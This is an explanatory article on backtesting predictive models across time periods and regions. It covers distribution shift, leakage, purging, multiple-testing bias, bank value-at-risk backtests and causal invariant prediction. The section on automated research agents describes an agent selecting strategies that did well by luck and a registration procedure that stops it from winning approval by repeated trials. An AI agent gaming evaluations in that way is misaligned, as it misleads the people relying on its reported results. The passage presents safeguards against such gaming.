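# Backtesting AI systems across time and place: training on one period or region and testing on another

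## What is a backtest across time or place?

A backtest tests a predictive model on past data as if nobody yet knew the outcomes. Banks and trading firms run backtests before they trust a model with money, and meteorologists do much the same, calling it hindcasting. Machine-learning researchers use the design more broadly, training a model on data from one period or region and testing it on another to judge how well it performs when conditions differ from those in its training data. A backtest across place uses a country, hospital or city that was not in the training data, instead of a later year.

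The procedure comes from finance, where analysts replay history in order, give the model only the data available at each date, and distrust any strategy found by trying many on the same past. Causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers causes from data, adds a reason to vary the setting. A relation that reflects a cause should be invariant, meaning that it holds in every setting, while a coincidental one tends to fail when the setting changes.

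### The ordinary test

Most tests of machine-learning models start from a single pool of data. The developer shuffles the pool, sets a fifth of it aside, trains the model on the rest and measures its accuracy on the part set aside. Cross-validation repeats this until every part of the pool has been the test set once. Because the training and test data are random draws from the same pool, the score estimates how the model would do on more data from that pool, but not how it would do next year or in a country where nobody has collected data.

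Shuffling can also make a model look better than it is. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, tried to predict maize yields from satellite images, using 6,404 yield records from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. Adjei measured performance with R², the share of the variation in yields that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than guessing the average yield of the test fields scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero. On random splits, nine versions of the model scored between 0.17 and 0.30. Adjei then trained each version on four countries and tested it on the fifth, taking each country in turn. All nine scored between -0.09 and -0.03.

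Much of the lost skill may never have existed. Average yields in the data range from 1,256 kilograms per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. The averages and record counts that Adjei gives for each country imply that guessing the national average for every field, without any satellite data, would score about 0.27 on the pooled records. The best model scored 0.30. A random split can therefore hardly distinguish a model that detects the condition of the crop from one that has only learned to tell the five countries apart, which would not help it predict yields in a sixth.

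### Domains and shifts

A domain is a group of data from one source, such as Kenya, a single hospital or the year 2019. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a domain as a joint distribution over inputs X and outcomes Y. For a model that predicts crop yields from satellite readings, this is roughly how often each combination of reading and yield occurs. Papers on causality call a domain an "environment". If a developer trains a model on Kenyan fields and tests it on Rwandan ones, Kenya is the source domain and Rwanda is the target domain. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later applied to.

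Such a shift can take two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. This would occur if Rwanda had more wet highland fields than Kenya, but a field with a given greenness and rainfall yielded the same in both countries. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which more Kenyan data will not fix. It would occur if Rwandan farmers used more fertiliser, which the satellite does not record, because the same greenness and rainfall would then go with a different harvest.

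Different causes of a drop in accuracy need different remedies. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If accuracy fell only because Maryland has more people whose employment was already hard to predict, the developer can give such people more weight in the West Virginia data and retrain. If people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states, the developer needs new records from Maryland or new variables.

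In practice the two forms usually arrive together. Duan and colleagues follow a US online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The model learned from people who first bought between January and September 2012, and the firm applied it to people who first bought between October 2013 and February 2014. In between, the firm had launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, when no earlier offer had exceeded a 20% discount. The promotion drew in different customers, which is covariate shift. It also reversed a relation: large discounts sent by email had gone with customers leaving, and now went with customers staying. A neural network's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random customer who left as riskier than a random customer who stayed, fell from 0.729 to 0.676. (A coin toss would score 0.5.)

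Adjei attributes the maize result to a third pattern, label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes. This fits the finding that the countries hardest to predict, Nigeria and Rwanda, were those whose yields differed most from the rest. But Adjei also notes that satellite images do not show soil fertility, farm inputs or crop variety. If those factors explain the difference in yields, then similar images go with different harvests, and the maize case is at least partly concept shift.

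The usual summary of a backtest's results is the shift gap. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, define it as accuracy on the target domain minus accuracy on the source domain, both measured on examples the model did not train on. A negative gap means the model did worse in the new domain. They point out that changes in inputs, in outcomes and in the relation between them can all affect the gap, and that real shifts are nearly always an unknown mixture of the three.

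### The four-cell comparison

Another weakness of the shift gap is that the target may simply be a harder place to predict. For example, suppose one copy of a model that identifies the crop in each field is trained on country A and another on country B, and both are tested in both countries. The figures here are invented.

| | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained in A** | 90% | 75% |
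| **Trained in B** | 84% | 78% |

The model from A loses 15 points when it moves to B, and it is tempting to call all 15 the price of moving. Yet a model trained on B's own data reaches only 78% there. Perhaps B's crops look more alike, or its field records contain more mistakes. Whatever the reason, 12 of the 15 points arise because B is harder, and only 3 because the model came from elsewhere:

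90 − 75 = (90 − 78) + (78 − 75)

This way of splitting the fall comes from *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023), which calls the 15 points the source drop and the 3 points the target drop.

The bottom row can mislead in the opposite direction. The model from B scores 84% in A, 6 points better than in B, so a developer who looked only at the shift gap would see no problem. But a local model scores 90% in A, so the model from B falls 6 points short there, and the shift gap hides this because A is easier. Averaging over both directions cancels the differences in difficulty. The mean source drop is (15 − 6)/2, or 4.5 points, and the mean target drop is (3 + 6)/2, also 4.5. A study can therefore report average drops without much worry if every domain serves as both source and target, but not if it has only one target.

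Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains in language tasks such as sentiment analysis and summarisation, and found that a large source drop often reflected a move to a harder domain. The same thing happens with images. In *WILDS*, an early collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields. It scored 77.1% on other photographs from the source regions and 51.2% on photographs from other continents, a source drop of about 26 points. The researchers then replaced some of the European training photographs with ones from the target fields. On the same test photographs, the model with target data in its training set scored 63.3% and the purely European one 49.6%. That difference of 13.7 points is about half the source drop. It may understate how much the move lowers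 the score, because a model that has to fit both sets of fields can do worse than one trained for the target alone.

Sometimes a model does worse in one place only because outcomes there are harder to predict from the available information. In the same work, Koh and colleagues predicted which pedestrians stopped by New York police were carrying an illegal weapon. At a threshold that caught 60% of the weapons across the city, 7.5% of the people flagged in the Bronx had one, compared with 22.4% in Manhattan. Training on the same number of examples, all from the Bronx, did not improve the Bronx result, which was 7.4%.

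The comparison is only fair if both models learn from equal amounts of data. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for detecting shadows in overhead images of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix, uses 450 training images for the local model and 450 for the model trained on the other two cities, so that a difference between their results reflects geography rather than training set size. *OT on the Map* (2026) also defines the penalty for transfer by comparing a source-trained model with a target-trained one on the same target data.

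But people usually move a model because the target has little data of its own. Koh and colleagues could not train a full-sized model on target data alone for any of their ten datasets, so the wheat comparison used a mixture. The plain shift gap is a reasonable guide when a dataset has hundreds of domains and chance decides which of them go into the test, as with their photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, because the two groups should then be about equally hard. It is less reliable between two countries, since one country's data may be harder than the other's.

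### Robustness and adaptability

Robustness is how well a model performs on the target when it is left unchanged, as we have assumed so far. Adaptability is how well it performs, and how quickly it reaches that performance, once it may learn from some of the target's data. ISO (2023), the international standards body, makes a similar distinction in ISO/IEC 25059, its quality model for AI systems. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances", and functional adaptability as the degree to which a system can take in information from data or from its own past actions and use it in later predictions. This definition of robustness is too broad for a backtest, which can only test the circumstances in its data.

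Robustness and adaptability require different tests. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) describes a test of robustness alone, in which researchers froze the weights of a crop-mapping model and ran it on 37 datasets from new places and seasons. Tests of adaptability vary in how much data from the target place or period the model sees. It may see only inputs, such as satellite images of Rwanda without harvest records, or it may get some harvest records too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists these arrangements and uses the term "domain generalization" only when the model sees no target data before the test. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which arrangement the test used.

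The best approach can depend on how much target data is available. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, moved crop-mapping models among sites in the US Soybean Belt and from there to Vojvodina in Serbia. They compared using a model unchanged with fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small number of labelled examples from the target. With about 3,000 labelled samples per crop class in an area the size of one satellite scene, a new model trained on local data typically produced more accurate maps than a transferred one. Below some threshold, which varied with the region and its crops, local training became unstable and adapting a model from elsewhere was the better choice.

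Adaptation also depends on when the outcomes arrive. The retailer had to wait a year to learn whether a customer had left. When it built its model in September 2013, it could not use anyone who had first bought since October 2012, so it had no outcomes from customers who joined under the promotion. A backtest that let the model learn from those customers immediately would have overstated how well it could adapt in practice.

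### What a result can support

Suppose a maize model trained in the other four countries does fairly well in Rwanda. The narrowest claim is that it works on Rwandan fields like those in the test, from the same years. This claim holds as long as the test fields are a representative sample of such fields, and with 1,138 Rwandan records the sampling error is modest.

A claim about further countries needs much more support, because it treats the tested countries as exchangeable domains, meaning draws from one population whose order and labels carry no information. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state this assumption for leave-one-domain-out testing, in which each domain takes a turn as the target. The sample size for such a claim is the number of countries. Adjei has 6,404 records but only five countries, and results varied widely among them. For a given model, the standard deviation of R² across countries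 was between 0.32 and 0.70, while changing the kind of satellite feature changed the pooled score by less than 0.07. Even simply predicting the average yield of the other four countries scored -0.14 in Tanzania and -2.12 in Nigeria, though Nigeria's coarser records may explain part of the difference. Tanzania's yields closely resemble Kenya's, so testing only on Tanzania would have given a researcher little idea of how the model would perform in Nigeria.

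Claims about the future are even harder to support, because nobody can randomly sample data from next year. A walk-forward test trains a model on data up to a date, tests it on the period that follows, then moves the date forward and repeats. This shows how well the model performed through a series of past changes. Applying the result to the future requires assuming that coming changes will resemble past ones in kind and size. That assumption failed for the retailer. Its earlier discounts had never gone above 20%, so even a careful backtest using only customers from before October 2012 could not have included anything like the promotion that reversed the meaning of a large discount.

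## What does finance teach about backtesting?

Financial backtests go wrong in two main ways. Information from after the forecast date gets into the test, or a researcher tries so many strategies that one of them does well by luck. Analysts have developed remedies for both problems, and bank regulators have written a backtest with fixed pass marks into their capital rules.

### The walk-forward test

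*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of models that rank shares by expected return, uses a typical walk-forward test. Its data cover 1,161 trading days, from 2 February 2017 to 3 December 2021. The first round has four steps:

1. Train the model on days 1 to 500.
2. Use days 501 to 560 to choose among versions of it.
3. Skip days 561 to 580.
4. Test the chosen version on days 581 to 705.

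The training and test periods then both move forward by 125 days, so the second round trains on days 126 to 625 and tests on days 706 to 830. Four rounds fit into the data, and a fifth would need 1,205 days. Together, the test periods form one 500-day record in which every forecast comes from a model trained only on earlier data.

This design uses a rolling window, which drops the oldest 125 days each time it adds new ones. An expanding window, which traders also call anchored, keeps its starting point, so the second round would train on days 1 to 625. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* uses a rolling window so that the training set stays the same size and a change in accuracy cannot come from having more data. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (2024) also uses a rolling window, with 1,000 days for training, 250 for selection and 250 for testing. An expanding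 window makes more sense if the developer would use the full history in practice and has reason to think old relationships in the data still hold.

A walk-forward test has to trade training data against test data. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proved that if training data always come before test data, then

α + β ≤ 1

where α is the smallest share of the history that any round trains on, and β is the share that the rounds test between them. A developer who wants every round to train on at least 60% of the history can test on at most 40% of it. In the example above both shares are 43%, and the remaining 14% goes on the selection days, the skipped days and 81 unused days at the end.

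Ordinary cross-validation gets around this limit by training on data from after the test period. Li tried it on pure noise, where there is nothing to predict. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.32 when the five test sets consisted of shuffled days and 0.004 when each was an unbroken block of days, although both versions used the same amount of future data. The harm depends on how close the future data are to the test day, and shuffling usually puts a test day's immediate neighbours into the training set.

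### Purging and the embargo

Neighbouring days are a problem because their outcomes often overlap. Suppose that each morning, before the market opens, a model forecasts a share's return over the five trading days starting that day. The test period runs from Monday 1 March to Friday 12 March 2021. The training case for Monday 22 February covers prices up to Friday 26 February, so a trader would know its outcome before the test began. But the case for Tuesday 23 February runs until the evening of 1 March, so a trader would not know its outcome when the test began that morning. Purging drops the training cases whose outcomes overlap the test period, which in this example are those for 23 to 26 February.

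Cross-validation in blocks also needs protection after the test period because, unlike a walk-forward test, it trains on later data. The outcome of the last test case, on 12 March, depends on prices up to Thursday 18 March, so purging also removes the training cases of 15 to 18 March. An embargo then removes some further cases, because their inputs can still contain prices that determined test outcomes. If the inputs include the share's average return over the previous five trading days, for example, this is true of every training case from 19 to 25 March.

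| Trading days in 2021 | Use in block cross-validation |
|---|---|
| Up to 22 February | Training |
| 23 to 26 February | Purged |
| 1 to 12 March | Test |
| 15 to 18 March | Purged |
| 19 to 25 March | Embargo |
| From 26 March | Training |

Some researchers call a gap before the test an "embargo". In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, the inputs use windows of up to 20 days, so the embargo skips 20 days to keep the inputs of the first test days from overlapping the last training days. This makes the test data more independent of the training data, but it does not remove anything a trader would have lacked, because a trader using the model live would have the same overlap. The gap for outcomes is compulsory. Li points out that even a walk-forward test must leave at least as much time as an outcome takes to arrive, which is a year for the online retailer that waited that long to learn whether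 a customer had left.

Purged cross-validation makes good use of scarce data. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removed five days around each test block, so it could test on the entire sample. As the study acknowledges, however, some test blocks come before some of the training data. A model trained on 2019 and 2021 and tested on 2020 already has data on how events turned out. Li's analysis confirms that a gap removes only short-lived dependence, so the model keeps the advantage of having trained on data that reflects a lasting change. A developer needs the walk-forward version to find out how a model performs when the future is unlike the past.

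### Leakage in a correctly ordered test

Even when the training days come before the test days, the inputs and assumed trades on a test day can contain later information. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. The researchers tested six kinds of model on 439 large US shares and 186 large Chinese ones, using yearly walk-forward tests from 2016 to 2024. In the correct version, the model uses data up to one day's close and buys at the next morning's open. The researchers then broke one rule at a time while keeping the model, the split and the trading costs the same.

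Each run's score is its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. The ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, μ, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, σ. With q returns a year, the annual Sharpe ratio is (μ/σ)√q. The table gives the results for ridge regression, a simple linear model, forecasting five days ahead.

| Rule broken | US | China |
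|---|---|---|
| None (Sharpe ratio of the correct version) | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Input averages include the next three days | +19.43 | +21.70 |
| Model sees the whole day's prices, then buys at that morning's open | +21.65 | +26.16 |
| Model sees the closing price, then buys at that same close | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Inputs scaled with statistics from the full history | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Links between shares estimated partly from later returns | −0.05 | −0.05 |

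Two of the five errors account for nearly all the inflation, and this pattern held across most models and in both markets. These two errors are deliberately extreme, and a Sharpe ratio of 20 would make most analysts suspicious. The near-zero results apply only to this kind of data and trading rule, so they do not show that scaling inputs on the full history is always harmless.

Other timing errors are harder to notice because they can lower a score, so a modest score doesn't show that the timing is right. In *QuantCortex*, Chan and Lee (2026) took the portfolio decisions of several strategies from 2018 to 2025 and credited each new portfolio with the return from just before it could trade. Among funds covering sectors of the US economy, a strategy of buying recent losers fell from a Sharpe ratio of 0.439 to 0.055, because its return now included the losses that had led it to buy. A strategy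 of buying recent winners rose slightly, from 0.494 to 0.526. That put it ahead of a machine-learning model, which fell from 0.529 to 0.409. Leaving out trading costs also changed the ranking, moving the machine-learning model from second to first among country funds.

Chan and Lee also point out that all their funds still existed when they collected the data, which nobody choosing funds in 2018 could have known. A language model may also bring in later information if its pretraining text covers the test period. The same principle applies outside finance to any input with a date. For example, a test of a harvest forecast due in June should not use satellite images from August.

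### The best of many worthless strategies

Even without leakage, a backtest can mislead if the researcher ran it many times. Take a strategy with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. Measured over a single year, its Sharpe ratio will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1. A researcher who tests ten such strategies and reports the best one is reporting the largest of ten random draws. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected size of that best score:

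E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here N is the number of independent strategies, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For ten strategies, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and 1.79. The expected best score is therefore 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57, although the winner's expected Sharpe ratio in the following year is still zero.

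A longer history reduces the role of luck. With y years of data, the expected best score falls by a factor of √y. Turning this around gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years needed to keep the expected best score of N worthless strategies down to a chosen level S:

y ≈ (E[max] / S)²

For 45 strategies, E[max] is 2.24, so with five years of data the luckiest will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a researcher should try no more than 45 independent strategies with five years of data, and no more than seven with two years. Staying within these limits does not prove that a strategy works, since a backtest can overfit on a longer history too.

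The researchers also generated 1,000 days of random prices and tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on them, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the point at which to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero. The formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent strategies. The actual figure was lower, probably because many versions made nearly the same trades and so were not independent. The limit of 45 is therefore cautious when strategies resemble one another.

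The strategy that performs best in a backtest can even do worse than average afterward. In another simulation, Bailey and colleagues forced every strategy to have the same average return over the whole period, so the strategies that did best in the first half did worst in the second.

Setting aside a test set does not solve the problem if the researcher checks every strategy on it and keeps the best, because the test set is then part of the search. One solution is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy with the best score that luck would produce, instead of with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applied it to a log of 545 trials and a test period of only 139 days. The threshold was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of the strategies came close to it.

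This correction requires knowing the number of trials, which researchers often do not report. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, notes that researchers whose systems generate many strategies often present the best one without saying how many were tried. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) reports finding no earlier system of this kind that corrected for the number of trials it ran, and describes a system that records every trial automatically.

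### Choosing an AI model on one held-out region

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests many AI models on one held-out region and picks the best. In an invented example, suppose ten crop-mapping models would each average 75% accuracy across many regions. In any one region, each model's score differs from its average by a random amount of its own, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten will score, on average, 1.57 × 5, or about 8 points, above its 75% average. The developer would report 83% but could expect 75% in the next region.

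Collecting more fields from the same region would help little, because the luck comes from how well a model happens to suit that region. Adding regions would help, just as adding years does in the Sharpe ratio calculation. If the developer chose the model by its average score over five regions, the expected excess would fall to 8/√5, or about 3.6 points.

In practice the excess is probably smaller than this, because similar models tend to do well and badly in the same places. Two models whose scores always rise and fall together count as one trial. But the number of trials should also include versions the developer tried and dropped, such as those with other training settings. The simplest protection is to choose the model using other regions and test only that model on the held-out region.

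### Controlling automated research agents

AI agents can propose, test and discard strategies continuously, so there may be no final number of trials to correct for. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure, Promote, that limits the chance of ever approving a worthless strategy across a whole research programme. The paper sets that limit at 5%.

When an agent proposes a strategy, it must register the exact code and trading costs, and the strategy receives a share of the 5% error budget. Only returns after registration count as evidence. The procedure tracks the evidence like a gambler's winnings, starting at 1 and multiplying by 1 + λY each day, where Y is the day's return after costs, scaled and capped to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is the fraction staked. The full procedure averages the winnings from five fixed values of λ. If the strategy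 has no edge, the winnings do not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that they ever reach a level K is at most 1/K.

With 24 strategies and equal shares, each must reach 24/0.05, or 480. The chance that at least one worthless strategy reaches 480 is at most 24 × 1/480, or 5%, however often the agent checks. Dropping a strategy does not return its share to the budget, and a modified strategy needs a new share, so the agent cannot get extra attempts by making small changes.

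Benhamou and colleagues compared Promote with an ordinary significance test repeated as data arrived. In 3,000 simulations with 24 worthless strategies, the repeated test approved at least one strategy 94.5% of the time, while Promote never approved any. In a second experiment, an agent picked strategies that had done well by chance before registration. The repeated test then approved a worthless strategy in 93.07% of simulations, compared with 1.77% for Promote.

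Promote is slow to approve strategies. In 70.1% of simulations, it approved a strategy with an edge of 14.4% a year before costs, after a median wait of 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years. It never approved a strategy with an edge of 4.8%. On market data from January 2015 to May 2026, none of 24 calendar-based rules passed, and the strongest reached only 1.93 against a required 480. In January 2016, the repeated significance test approved one of these rules, which traded industries in January and lost 0.90% a year over the full period.

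Promote relies on new data arriving after registration. A fixed held-out region cannot provide this once an agent has seen the scores. A developer who lets agents tune a crop model against the same Rwandan fields would need later harvests, or fields from new regions, to get a similar guarantee.

### Backtests in bank regulation

Banks also backtest models that estimate how much they could lose. Each day such a model produces a value-at-risk figure, a loss the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank capital, supervisors count how often losses exceeded this figure over the past 250 trading days. With a correct model, this should happen 2.5 times on average. The count puts the model in a green, amber or red zone, which affects how much capital the bank must hold.

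The chance that a correct model has exactly k breaches is C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. Adding up these chances gives 99.97% for nine breaches or fewer and 89.22% for four or fewer. The difference, 10.75%, is the chance that a correct model lands in amber. The table's probabilities for two models that understate risk come from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the zones and called the middle one yellow.

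| Zone | Breaches | Capital multiplier | Correct model (1% of days) | Breaches on 2% of days | Breaches on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.22% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.75% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model that breaks its limit twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result. No single pass mark would catch most bad models without also failing many good ones, so the Committee created a middle zone. Under the 1996 framework, it is up to a bank in that zone to show that its model is sound. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely, and over five separate years a correct model has a 43% chance of leaving the green zone at least once.

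The calculation assumes that breaches are independent, but a sudden change in markets can cause many of them within days. The Committee accepted that ten breaches with one cause might call for a different response from ten unrelated ones. The current rules also require two counts of breaches, one based on the bank's actual results and the other on the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. Supervisors use the higher count, which can raise a correct model's chance of being rated amber above 10.75%.

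US guidance on the wider use of models in banking is much less specific. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It defines outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened, and lists back-testing as one way to do this. It also mentions "out-of-time testing", which uses a period outside the training data. If errors persist beyond the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. But the guidance sets no test length or pass mark. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

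SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other AI models. Banks should use their own risk management to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, announced plans in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to request information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds. Later that year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on testing and performance monitoring.

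## What does causal discovery contribute, and do causal predictors generalise better?

A backtest can show that a model lost accuracy in a new region, but not which inputs to trust in the next one. Causal discovery suggests keeping only the inputs that directly cause the outcome, because their relation to it should be the same everywhere. This rule is mathematically sound, but its assumptions rarely hold in ordinary datasets. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the rule on 16 prediction tasks and found that models using every available input were more accurate in new domains than models limited to causes.

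### Why a causal relation should carry over

Suppose that rainfall and fertiliser determine maize yields, apart from some random variation, and that a healthy crop looks greener to a satellite. Greenness helps to predict the harvest, but it is a result of healthy growth, not a cause. A new satellite sensor changes the relation between measured greenness and yield without changing the effect of a given amount of rain and fertiliser.

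Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, state that the distribution of an outcome, given all its direct causes, is the same in every domain as long as nothing that differs between the domains directly affects the outcome. The causes can become more or less common, which is covariate shift, but there is no concept shift.

This holds only for the complete set of causes. If the data omit fertiliser, as in the earlier Rwandan example, the relation between rainfall and yield can change even though rainfall is a cause of yield.

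### Invariant causal prediction

A researcher who doesn't know the causes can use this condition in reverse, by looking for inputs whose relation to the outcome stays the same. Peters and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, invariant causal prediction (ICP), which compares data from two or more domains:

1. List every possible set of inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether one regression fits all the domains. A fast version fits the regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each domain. For the empty set, this means checking whether the outcome itself has the same mean and variance.
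3. Reject every set that fails the test at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
4. Return only the inputs that appear in every accepted set.

In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, one gene's activity varied more when researchers had disabled other genes, so the empty set failed. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that second gene passed.

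The last step is cautious because several sets can pass. If both {rainfall} and {rainfall, greenness} pass, either could be the true set of causes, and only rainfall is in both. This caution gives ICP its error guarantee. If S* is the true set of causes and Ŝ is the set that ICP returns, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

Everything in Ŝ belongs to every accepted set, so if S* is accepted, Ŝ cannot contain anything outside it. A valid test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, so at a 5% level the chance that ICP selects even one false cause is at most 5%. This guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so testing more sets does not weaken it, whereas trying more trading strategies makes a false discovery more likely.

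The guarantee for the main version of ICP assumes that relations are linear, that errors are normally distributed, that no hidden variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, and that the differences between domains do not act directly on the outcome. An unrecorded crop disease that struck only one country would break the last assumption. The researcher doesn't need to know what differs between the domains, and can even divide a single dataset into domains using a variable that the outcome could not have affected, such as one measured earlier. Computing time also limits the method, because each extra input doubles the number of sets to test, and twenty inputs give more than a million.

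ICP often returns no inputs, which does not break its guarantee but gives the developer nothing to use. This can happen when the domains are so alike that the empty set passes, when two accepted sets have no input in common, or when every set fails. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) found that every set failed for data on the activity of ten genes, which they attributed to the many unobserved variables in the system.

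### A worked example

Suppose an input X1 causes the outcome, Y = X1 + e, and the outcome causes a second input, X2 = Y + u, where e and u are random noise. X1, e and u are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. X1 and e each have variance 1, and u has variance 0.25 in the first training domain.

ICP's output depends on how the second training domain differs from the first. The table covers the case where the tests have enough data to detect every real difference.

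| Change in the second training domain | Sets that pass | ICP returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | Nothing |
| Variance of u rises to 1 | Empty set, {X1} | Nothing |
| Variance of X1 rises to 3 | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 |
| Both changes | {X1} | X1 |

In the second row, the extra noise in X2 has no effect on Y, so Y looks the same in both domains and the empty set passes. In the third row, ICP correctly identifies X1 as the cause, but causes are not always the best predictors. A model with both inputs would be just as stable across these two domains and much more accurate.

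To see when the cause alone is the better predictor, suppose a developer trains one model on both inputs and another on X1 alone, using data from the first domain. X1 predicts Y with an error variance of 1, and X2 measures it with an error variance of 0.25, so X2 deserves four times the weight. The best predictor from both inputs is 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2. In a target domain where u has variance t, its error is

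Y − (0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2) = 0.2e − 0.8u

and its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64t. With X1 alone, the error is always e, so the mean squared error is always 1.

| Variance of u in the target (t) | Both inputs, trained on source | X1 alone | Both inputs, retrained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (as in training) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

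The causal predictor has the lower error only when t exceeds 1.5, six times its value in training. Above that, the other model's error can grow without limit. The theoretical case for causal predictors is that a predictor based on the complete set of causes has the smallest worst-case error if the inputs can shift by any amount. When shifts are milder, the developer gives up accuracy for unneeded protection.

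The last column shows that this argument is about robustness, not adaptability. Once the developer has outcomes from the target, a model retrained on both inputs always beats one that uses X1 alone, because even a very noisy measurement of Y contains some information about Y.

Finding only some of the causes can be worse than finding none. Kostin and colleagues analyse an example in which an outcome has two causes and two effects, each with noise of variance 1. Between source and target, the averages of both causes rise by t, and one effect rises by t more than the change in the outcome explains. A model with all four inputs has a squared error of 1/3 + t²/9, while one with just the two causes has an error of 1, so the causal model is more accurate only when t exceeds about 2.4. Adding the stable effect to the two causes lowers the error to 1/2, however large the shift.

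Suppose only the first cause had differed between the training domains. ICP would then return only that cause. That answer is correct, but a model built on it would not account for the rise in the second cause, and its error would be 2 + t².

ICP also needs meaningful input variables, and an image provides only pixels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in 2019, is meant to avoid this problem. It trains a model to compute features from the raw inputs so that the same final predictor is optimal for every training domain.

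### The test on 16 real tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the rule on tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They took 14 of the 16 from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data. For each task they sorted the inputs by hand, drawing on published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

- **Causal** inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
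- **Arguably causal** inputs include all the causal ones, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome or that may both affect it and respond to it.
- **Anti-causal** inputs are ones that the outcome almost certainly affects, with no good case for the reverse.

One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes. Four of the 25 inputs counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

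The researchers then trained boosted trees, neural networks and other models on each set of inputs, about 42,000 in total, and compared their accuracy in the source and target domains. In all 16 tasks, models trained on every input were the most accurate in both domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs came next, and those with only the causal inputs came last.

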